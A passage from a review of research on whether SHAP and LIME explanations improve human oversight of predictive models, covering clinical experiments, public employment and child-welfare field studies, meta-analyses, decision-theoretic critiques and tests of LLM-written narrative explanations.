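Clinicians often like attributions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model's predictions. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) also praised SHAP charts, often because the charts matched their clinical experience, though one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was.

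Greater trust could help when people reject accurate advice. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (2025), doctors received highly accurate advice without explanations and still misjudged 29% of cases. Their comments suggested that they wanted reasons when the advice differed from their own estimate. If explanations had persuaded them to accept the advice more often, their accuracy would have risen.

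*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reported a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so it cannot show what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% after correct advice and fell by 7% after incorrect advice.

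Citations in advice from language models raise the same concern as attributions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were wrong at first and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one, even though a reader can check a citation. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

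Experience may help people resist incorrect automated advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis with several kinds of explanation. Lay participants showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Chanda and colleagues found a similar but weak pattern among clinicians. Those more experienced in examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, and accuracy fell most among those who rarely did such examinations. If a hospital uses explanations to make up for a lack of expertise, the staff who receive them may be the least able to use them.

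## Field evidence from public services

Even when experimenters recruit professionals, they usually give them cases where the outcome is already known and their decisions affect nobody. In a public agency, a counsellor rates someone who has just lost a job, and it takes a year to find out whether the rating was right. Field studies can follow such decisions to their outcomes, but researchers have less control over which staff see which information.

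### Job counsellors and college graduates

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at the public employment service of an EU country. When people register as unemployed there, a counsellor must rate their risk of long-term unemployment (a year or more out of work involuntarily) as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw a machine-learning model's rating and risk score for each person. They kept or replaced the model's rating, then stated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5.

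The researchers randomly chose three of the six centres, with 79 counsellors, to see SHAP factors alongside the prediction. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw only the prediction. The screen listed six of the model's 95 features. For a high rating, it listed the six that raised the risk most, so the counsellor saw none of the features that lowered it.

In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. The published results cover 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. A counsellor was right to keep the rating if the person became long-term unemployed, and right to lower it otherwise.

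Wan and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much more or less often one group was right than the other in cases with similar risk scores and from the same quarter of the year. They also separated cases by whether college education was among the six factors, or would have been if the centre had shown them. Counsellors with explanations were right less often than those without, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the factors and by 13.9 points when it was.

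They singled out college education because counsellors and the model seemed to disagree about it. The model treated a college education as a sign of higher risk, but counsellors in the prediction-only group tended to lower the ratings of people who had one, as if they thought it protected against unemployment.

A second regression separates the ratings that counsellors kept from those they lowered. Adding up its coefficients gives these differences in accuracy between counsellors with and without explanations:

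| | College education among the six factors | College education not among them |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor kept the high rating | −7.3 points | −2.4 points |
| Counsellor lowered it | −19.2 points | +2.3 points |

Most of the damage was in cases where counsellors overruled the model about graduates, which they had done fairly well without explanations. In general, ratings that counsellors lowered were right 43 percentage points less often than ratings they kept, but the gap was only 16 points when college education would have appeared in the explanation. When counsellors saw the explanations, that smaller gap was 28 points.

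Wan and colleagues propose that the explanation draws attention to the disputed feature and away from everything else. A counsellor who reads that a degree raises the risk of unemployment may dispute that claim and give too little weight to other factors, such as the person's age or work history. This resembles the laboratory finding that people use their intuitions to decide when to overrule an AI, but here the explanation seems to have made those intuitions less useful.

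The counsellors' confidence partly fits this account. When college education was on the list, explanations raised confidence by about 0.17 points on the five-point scale if counsellors kept the rating, and lowered it slightly if they changed it. But the researchers did not measure attention, so the mechanism remains a plausible interpretation.

Wan and colleagues don't think such conflicts are always harmful. If counsellors have information that the model lacks, a visible disagreement could improve the decision. An agency can't tell in advance whether a disagreement will help or harm, and these counsellors got no feedback on their accuracy that could have shown them.

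### Only six job centres

The trial has thousands of cases, but the researchers randomised only six job centres. Cases from one centre share a local labour market, a manager and office habits, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. The paper does not mention adjusting its standard errors (estimates of how far a result might be off by chance) for the grouping of cases by centre or by counsellor.

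With about 950 cases per centre, if just 1% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between centres, the adjustment would raise the standard error on the 3.5-point difference from 1.5 points to about 5. The difference could then easily be due to chance.

There are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six centres get explanations. Even if all three centres with explanations had done worse than all the others, a gap that extreme in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of the 20 assignments, or 10% of the time. A two-sided test based on these assignments could therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold.

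Local job markets may also have differed, especially as the pandemic began during the trial. If people near the centres with explanations found work a little more easily, high ratings that were kept would be wrong more often there, and ratings that were lowered would be right more often. The right-hand column of the table shows this pattern, so part of the 3.5-point difference may not be due to the explanations.

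The result for graduates is harder to dismiss because both lowered and kept ratings became less accurate. Better job prospects for graduates near those centres would have made lowered ratings more accurate, and worse prospects would have made kept ratings more accurate. The fall in both suggests that counsellors got worse at telling which graduates were at risk, although the fall for kept ratings is small enough to be chance.

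The counsellors also may not have held the belief that the mechanism requires. Wan and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of changed ratings and assumed that counsellors shared it. But a high rating can only go down, so any feature that leads the model to predict high risk will tend to accompany downward changes, whatever counsellors believe. This inference affects only the explanation for the drop in accuracy for graduates, not the evidence that it occurred. Because college education was the only disputed feature the researchers identified, it is unclear from the trial whether other disagreements would have the same effect.

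A rating can also change the outcome it predicts. If counsellors give more help to people they rate as high risk, some of those people will find work because of that help, and their ratings will look wrong in the data.

Earlier reports on the same trial were less negative. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations slightly raised confidence and had a "negligible effect" on decision quality. It appeared before the December 2021 data existed, so it must have measured quality differently. The two findings may be compatible, because the later one covers only high ratings. The six centres registered about 45,000 people during the trial, roughly eight times the number of cases in the regression.

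Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, examined only counsellors' confidence. They identified the seven features that best predicted counsellors' final ratings and counted how many appeared in each explanation. When none appeared, counsellors with explanations were about a quarter of a point less confident than those without. When four or more appeared, the two groups were about equally confident. Counsellors were therefore more confident when an explanation matched what they already thought, whether or not the model was right.

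The 2022 paper argues that differences between centres are unlikely to explain this, because the effect grew with the overlap. This is reasonable, but the paper's significance test reshuffled individual cases instead of whole centres, so it too probably overstates the certainty. The paper also found that lowered ratings were associated with receiving a social integration subsidy, which the model treats as a strong sign of risk. That would make the subsidy a second disputed feature, but it is not on the 2024 list.

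A laboratory experiment could avoid most of these problems by randomising individuals and using cases with known answers. But the trial's most interesting result depends on beliefs that counsellors form over years of meeting jobseekers, and these would be harder to reproduce in a laboratory. A field study at a large multinational fashion company points in a similar direction to the trial. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) concluded that giving people interpretable algorithms may lower their performance, though this intervention differs from adding a list of factors to a score.

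### A ranking of ten factors in Sweden

The Swedish public employment service uses attributions routinely. Its system recommends whether a jobseeker should search alone, join a support programme or get more intensive help. According to *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024), caseworkers see the recommendation and a LIME-based ranking of the ten most important factors. Jobseekers see the top four.

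The ranking leaves out much of what a caseworker would need to judge the recommendation. It doesn't show whether a factor counted for or against the person. Caseworkers also don't see the estimated chance of finding work, how close it was to the threshold, or the system's accuracy, which the agency puts at 68%, compared with 57% for random guessing. The software always lists the length of the current spell of unemployment first, even when other factors mattered more.

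Berman and colleagues interviewed 15 managers, strategists and caseworkers in 2021, and some still called the tool a black box. The agency had written a separate document with examples of how the model works, including that living in an area with high unemployment places a person further from the job market. Berman and colleagues take this as a sign that caseworkers didn't find the ranking a sufficient explanation. They found no study of whether the system improved caseworkers' decisions.

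A later study, *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), measured what happened when caseworkers departed from the recommendations. It covered 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so different caseworkers dealt with similar people, almost as in a randomised trial.

If support goes to the people who need it most, jobseekers left to search alone should often find work. Rambjer estimated that the share of these jobseekers who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' decisions than if caseworkers had followed all of the algorithm's recommendations. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Jobseekers' overall employment was also lower when caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often.

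So in at least one service that displays attributions, overseers' changes made the results worse on average. This doesn't show that the attributions caused this, because every caseworker had the same system. Poor prediction doesn't fully explain it either. When caseworkers recorded that they had overruled a recommendation because someone was likely to find work, they did better than random selection would have. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims, and official guidance told them to consider jobseekers' wishes and how much a programme would help.

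Job counsellors in Flanders may have more to add. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) studied risk scores there and concluded that the counsellors appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers.

### Child-welfare calls and a faulty score

The best-known field evidence that overseers can catch a machine's errors comes from a system that does not explain its scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It flags the reports with the highest predicted risk that a child will be removed from home, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report without investigating it.

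Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, often recording a zero where the database held a different value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off.

Workers relied on more than the faulty scores when deciding which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

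Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except near the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen flagged, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake.

The workers had what they needed to do this. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. The tool showed only a number, without an explanation or the inputs behind it.

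Workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with a score. Someone who relies mainly on the call and the records will investigate a dangerous case whether the screen shows 5 or 18. But workers weren't ignoring the tool. After the tool was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of all reports, but they investigated 71% of those that deserved a flag, up from 58%. Some recalculated scores may reflect facts that emerged only after the call, such as the identity of the abuser, which weakens the comparison.

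De-Arteaga and colleagues see two ways an explanation might have changed what workers did. If the screen had listed "previous reports: 0" for a family with several in its file, a worker might have discovered the fault. But workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file, which would have led them to miss more children at risk. The county's data can't show which would have happened because no worker saw an explanation.

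Two randomised trials in child protection have since found benefits from risk scores. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that when workers had access to an algorithm, fewer children were injured, and workers directed investigations towards children at greater risk, regardless of its predictions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials compared having the tool with not having it, so neither isolates the effect of an explanation, but they show that overseers can use a score well when they also have other information about the case.

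According to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, child-welfare screeners were less interested in how a model works than in why its prediction differed from what they expected. A SHAP chart usually compares the score with an average rather than with the screener's estimate, so if a screener expected a score of 15 and sees 6, the chart won't show which facts the screener considered but the model didn't account for.

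### Who sees explanations inside organisations

Outside such services, the people who use attributions have often not been overseers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Attributions, usually Shapley values, were the most popular kind of explanation. The most common users were engineers checking their own models, followed by specialists such as loan officers and content moderators. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which reports on a follow-up workshop, similarly concludes that current techniques mainly help developers debug models and do not provide transparency to people outside the organisation.

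These findings are old, and by 2024 most UK financial firms that used AI had some explanation method. But the Bank of England's figures don't distinguish between explanations read by engineers and those read by loan officers.

Bhatt and colleagues describe a company that explains credit models for banks. It generated the Shapley values only after the bank's staff had decided whether to override the model. Analysts used explanations before launch to check that the model relied on the features a person would use, and customer-support staff could use them to answer applicants' questions. Such a bank could truthfully report that it explains its credit decisions, even though the explanations come too late to affect whether staff override the model.

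Many organisations also told Bhatt and colleagues that an explanation succeeds when it closely matches an expert's intuition. This comparison is a sensible way to find bugs, but a risky way to test whether explanations help overseers, because the employment trial suggests that agreement with prior beliefs raises confidence whether or not the model is right. It would also favour models that make the same mistakes as experts.

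Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanations and how each organisation evaluated them. Every criterion was a proxy metric. The criterion for explanations given to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators was completeness, which requires only that the attributions add up to the correct total.

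## Pooled results and the dispute over experimental design

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a gain or loss of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to get a more precise estimate than any one of them provides. But some researchers think many of these experiments share a serious flaw, which pooling can't correct.

### Putting experiments on one scale

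In a meta-analysis, researchers search for every experiment that meets fixed criteria and convert each result to a common scale. The usual scale is the standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. In the loan experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, people who saw feature importance were 1.0 percentage point more accurate than those who saw only the recommendation. Individual scores had a spread of 11.0 points, so the standardised difference is 1.0 ÷ 11.0, or 0.09.

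The researcher then averages these differences, giving more weight to more precise results. Tasks and participants vary, so the true effect probably varies too. The average describes a typical experiment, and a particular bank could see a quite different effect.

### A gain of about one percentage point

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles about tasks with right and wrong answers. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted a model's output and experiments in which each person worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts did. In the main comparison, all 7,706 participants saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw explanations.

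| Explained predictions compared with predictions alone | Standardised difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and anchor rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
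| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Predictions with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 compared with no AI, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions themselves. Attributions were the only kind of explanation with an effect distinguishable from zero, but the differences between the three kinds could easily be due to chance. The attribution group is also broad, since it includes both heatmaps and overall rankings of a model's inputs.

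If scores have a spread of 11 points, as in the loan experiment, a standardised difference of 0.11 is a gain of about 1.2 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 2.1), or one extra correct decision in roughly 80. This conversion is only an illustration, because the spread depends on how many cases each person judges. Participants in the loan experiment judged 12 loans each, so luck alone would make their scores vary a lot. If luck were the only cause of the variation, having each person judge 120 loans would shrink the spread to about 3.5 points, and the same 1.2-point gain would be a standardised difference of about 0.35.

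Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were too little detail about how researchers assigned people to groups, and the exclusion of participants after assignment. Gains were much larger in the four high-risk studies than in the 17 low-risk studies, where the average of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. Haag describes the effect in the 12 studies with some concerns as significant, but the published interval includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval just includes zero.

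Explanations may still help, because the interval for the low-risk studies extends to 0.14, which would be 1.5 points on the loan task. Haag doesn't break down the attribution results by risk of bias, so it is unclear how much of the 0.11 would remain in the low-risk studies.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had already reached a similar estimate from far less data in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They made 11 comparisons between explained predictions and predictions alone, with 999 participants in total, and found an average difference of 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). The two meta-analyses share some articles, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Only four of the 11 comparisons tested attributions, and their results ranged from −0.49 to 0.01, with the lowest coming from groups of nine people.

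Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, which on the loan task would mean between 6.5 points worse and 8 points better. This range should matter more than the average to an agency that adds explanations to its own system, because the agency is in effect running a new experiment.

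They also found a large difference between kinds of data. People with explained advice outperformed people working alone by 0.72 on tasks involving text but by only 0.01 on tasks involving tabular data, which is what banks and benefits offices mostly use. However, seven of the eight comparisons with tabular data involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The difficulty of that prediction may explain the result better than the data format does.

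### Comparing the pair with its better member

People can decide better with a machine's help and still do worse than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). So the typical experiment did not achieve complementary performance, or synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either alone.

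The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right about 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

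When an agency adopts a model because it is more accurate than the staff, adding a person to oversee it usually lowers accuracy. Where the law requires a person anyway, it is more practical to ask which form of oversight works best, and synergy is not the right measure for that.

Experiments with explanations showed no more synergy than experiments without them, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. That advice goes further than this finding supports, because the finding comes mostly from comparing separate experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Haag's estimate is better evidence about explanations because it comes from comparing groups within the same experiment.

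### Does feedback make explanations useful?

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 articles behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 articles had conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the right answer after deciding.

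The table shows estimated synergy, with 95% intervals. A negative figure means that the combination did worse than its better member.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Conditions with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among participants who had explanations, those who also got feedback did better by about 0.60, although the interval for this difference starts at zero. Feedback made no clear difference among participants without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since a loan officer who kept seeing applicants repay even though their explanations showed a long bar for short employment could learn to give that bar less weight.

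The evidence for it is thin, however. None of the 74 articles varied feedback experimentally, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that favoured synergy. The direction of the result did not change when Berger and colleagues controlled for other study characteristics one at a time. But only four of the 10 articles with feedback also tested explanations, so the estimate of 0.30 rests on very few experiments.

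Those four include one study by Alufaisan and colleagues and one by Bansal and colleagues, and neither found that explanations clearly improved on advice without them. Bansal and colleagues also used an AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes synergy easier to achieve. A positive synergy score means that the person and the AI did better together than either did alone, and the score could be just as high if the explanation contributed nothing. Likewise, the −0.31 isn't evidence that explanations did harm.

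Feedback in most of these experiments was also immediate and complete. A bank waits months or years for feedback on its loans and gets none on the applicants it refused. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn less from delayed or unreliable feedback. In three datasets that recorded individual decisions in order, they found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Following the AI raises accuracy, but an overseer who learns to defer may catch fewer of its errors.

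### Could participants have known the best decision?

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) raises the more basic objection that researchers can't call a decision biased or flawed unless participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the possible actions, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score them. They also need some way to estimate how likely each outcome is, given what is on the screen.

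Their main example is an imaginary experiment about booking flights. Each of 500 participants sees 20 flights and a model's prediction of whether each will be late. The model is right 80% of the time. Some participants also see a LIME attribution. Participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. Participants who see attributions follow wrong predictions more often than the others, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

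But nobody told the participants how often flights are late. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, the chance that this one will be is 80%, and the participant should not book. If only one in ten is late, most such warnings are false alarms, so the chance is 31% and the participant should book. The imaginary participants also see the model's confidence, but the description is too vague to determine the right choice. Two people who reason perfectly could therefore make opposite choices because they guessed different rates of late flights.

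When participants do have enough information, researchers can look for the point at which a decision went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of error, which a loan officer could also make:

- **Prior:** starting with the wrong idea of how many applicants default.
- **Reception:** misreading the bar chart.
- **Updating:** reading the chart correctly but giving it too much or too little weight.
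- **Optimisation:** judging the risk correctly but choosing the wrong action, for example by refusing an applicant whose risk is below the bank's limit.

These errors call for different remedies. A clearer chart would help with the second but not with the first.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021 to see how common the problem is. The framework applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 14 paid all participants the same regardless of how well they decided.

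The loan experiment shows that participants may have little basis for judging the AI's recommendations. They practised on three loans, and the AI was right about two of them. That matched its accuracy in the main task, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate with confidence. The researchers also used their own estimate of the financial return to define the right decision, so participants were trying to match a standard they couldn't see.

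The objection limits what such studies can show about people's reasoning, but most of what randomised comparisons show about accuracy still holds. Hullman and colleagues accept that differences in what randomly assigned groups saw can cause differences in their accuracy. Haag's estimate for attributions is therefore still evidence of how they affected accuracy. It is less useful for explaining why the effect was so small, because participants may have been guessing at facts that a trained loan officer would know.

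Real overseers aren't always better informed than experimental participants, though. Swedish caseworkers, for instance, did not see their system's accuracy or the estimated chance that a jobseeker would find work. An experiment that withholds such information may predict the caseworkers' accuracy quite well. If they make poor decisions, the objection suggests blaming the agency that designed the screen before blaming them.

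### What an explanation could be worth

A small effect could mean that an explanation was poor, that people used it badly, or that there was little room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to measure how much room there was. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every piece of information relates to the outcome. The best average score that anyone could get from information *V* is:

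R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) × maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) × u(a, s)

Here *v* is what the person sees, *s* is the true outcome, *a* is the action, and *u(a, s)* is the score for that action when that outcome occurs. For each possible *v*, the ideal decision-maker works out how likely each outcome is and picks the action with the best expected score. The formula averages that score over everything the person might see.

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, and the bank scores one point for every correct decision. All the useful information on the application form sorts the applicants into three groups. Loan officers see the form and the model's recommendation but no explanation.

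| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Best decision for the group | Correct if officers follow it | Officers approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 36 | Approve | 36 | 40 |
| Middling | 30 | 21 | Approve | 21 | 20 |
| Weak | 30 | 9 | Refuse | 21 | 10 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the best score without any information about individuals. Of the 100 applicants, 66 would repay, so approving everyone gives 66 correct decisions.
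2. Find the best score from the form, which is 36 + 21 + 21 = 78. The difference of 12 is what Guo, Ustun and Hullman call the theoretical value of explanation, the most that better use of the form could add.
3. Find how much of that value people already capture. If the officers choose at random within each group, 53 of their approvals and 17 of their refusals are correct, a total of 70. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the officers' decisions could do no better. The remaining 8 are the human-complementary value.
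4. Run a randomised trial. If officers with attributions make 71 correct decisions, the attributions' behavioural value is 1, out of a possible 8.

Giving the ideal decision-maker an attribution would not raise the 78. Guo and colleagues prove that this is true of any explanation calculated only from the case and the model's output, because the ideal decision-maker already has both and could calculate the explanation too. Attributions can therefore help only people who use their information imperfectly, as every real loan officer does. A chart might draw an officer's attention to an overlooked fact or make a complicated pattern easier to see.

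The ceiling can rise if the officer has information that isn't on the form, such as the result of a call to the applicant's employer. Guo and colleagues allow for this by treating people's own decisions as additional information. If the form and those decisions together predict the outcome better than the form alone, the officers probably have information that the model wasn't given.

This leads them to disagree with Fok and Weld, who argued that an explanation must help people verify an answer. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful even if it reveals little about the right answer, for example by showing people that the model is unreliable and prompting them to rely on what they know. The reply is sound in theory, but neither of the two experiments they re-analyse clearly shows an attribution helping in this way.

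The first was Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. Compared with showing predictions alone, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. People did poorly without explanations, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), only about 3 points less than the real highlights, and the two intervals overlap considerably. The framework measures how large an improvement was and how large it could have been, but not whether people understood the explanation or simply deferred more to an accurate model.

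The second was Bansal and colleagues' experiment on the sentiment of book and beer reviews. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They say their method would have predicted the disappointing result, although they applied it only afterwards.

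Both examples suggest an inexpensive check before a full trial. A bank could work through the first three steps using old loans and a pilot in which officers decide without explanations. If the officers' decisions were already nearly as good as the information on the form allows, a better chart could improve them only a little, and the bank might do better to collect new information. The records would again omit refused applicants. The check is also harder when the information is text or images, because researchers have to group similar cases before they can estimate the ceiling.

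### Errors that an average hides

Haag's pooled estimates count every mistake equally and don't separate overreliance from underreliance. As in the example of a hundred cases, greater deference alone could produce the gain. If the AI is right about two-thirds of the time, as in the loan experiment, accepting 3.6 percentage points more of its recommendations, right and wrong alike, would raise accuracy by 1.2 points, which is the entire estimated gain from attributions.

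In a third condition of the loan experiment, participants saw the expected financial return from approving and from refusing each loan. They accepted 70.9% of wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% for people who saw only the recommendation. Yet their accuracy was almost the same, at 65.5% compared with 65.9%, because they also accepted more of the right recommendations. The difference in overreliance could be due to chance, but a meta-analysis of accuracy would have missed it even if it were real.

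Averages are even less informative when a few errors matter far more than the rest. For example, a system might decide 1,000 benefit claims and get 970 right. Twenty-five of its errors might be small overpayments, while each of the other five would leave a family without money for food. An overseer who caught those five, missed the overpayments and wrongly overruled ten correct decisions would lower accuracy from 97.0% to 96.5%, making things worse by the standard of synergy. But if a serious error is as bad as 50 small ones, and each wrongly overruled decision counts as a small error, the overseer would reduce the total harm from the equivalent of 275 small errors to 35.

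Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They say it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where an AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, and they recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Guo and colleagues' framework can do this too, because *u(a, s)* can give a serious error a much lower score than a small one. But both experiments they re-analysed counted every error equally.

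Changing the measure doesn't help if serious errors rarely appear in the experiment. If five in 1,000 claims involve a serious error, someone who judges 30 randomly chosen claims has an 86% chance of seeing none. Researchers usually solve this by including many more errors than a working system would make. But participants who see an error in every third case have good reason to look for errors, whereas an overseer who has just approved 200 sound decisions may have stopped looking. In a more realistic test, researchers would hide a few known serious errors in a long run of ordinary cases and count how many the overseers caught with and without attributions.

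## Experiments that change how attributions are presented

The small average gain from attributions may mean that the charts contain little useful information, or that people get them in the wrong form or at the wrong time. An officer may find a bar chart hard to read, see it only after the recommendation has shaped their view, or never learn which charts were misleading. Designers have proposed remedies for each problem.

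When a new way of presenting attributions improves decisions, the attributions themselves may not be the cause. Officers who have to think for 30 seconds before seeing a recommendation and an attribution chart might do just as well with the pause and the recommendation alone. To separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the attributions, an experiment needs four groups, with the old and new procedures each tested with and without attributions. Most experiments on presentation lack some of these groups.

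### Prose instead of a chart

A language model can turn SHAP values into a paragraph. A loan officer might read that an applicant's risk score is high mainly because of a missing credit history and a short time in the current job, and a good income only partly offsets this. Prose should help people who struggle with charts, and they seem to like it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Martens and others in which general users found such narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. The narratives also greatly improved users' understanding of the model's reasoning, but they didn't affect whether users agreed with its decisions.

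*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written narratives improve performance on five tasks. A model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, described the SHAP values for each prediction in prose. Similar texts had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same two language models also acted as the readers, with no human participants, and made 2,730 judgements about 60 weeks.

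| Task for the reader | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without prose | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
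| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. For that task, the researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with figures that made no sense for the season. The SHAP values and the prose accurately described how the model used these figures, and the prose apparently made the result sound reasonable. Readers given the prose called more forecasts reliable, whether or not the forecasts were reliable.

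The second experiment also included a placebo, a narrative written for a different week. Readers given this placebo were right 45.8% of the time. Real narratives raised readers' confidence, but not significantly more than the placebo did. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more easily swayed by fluent writing than language models, but that is a guess until someone repeats the tests with people.

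Marusich and colleagues did test people, but GPT-4o made each prediction itself and then gave its reasons. The experiment therefore tests whether fluent reasons help, which is a slightly different question from whether SHAP values in prose help. The 320 participants judged 20 cases each, predicting either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

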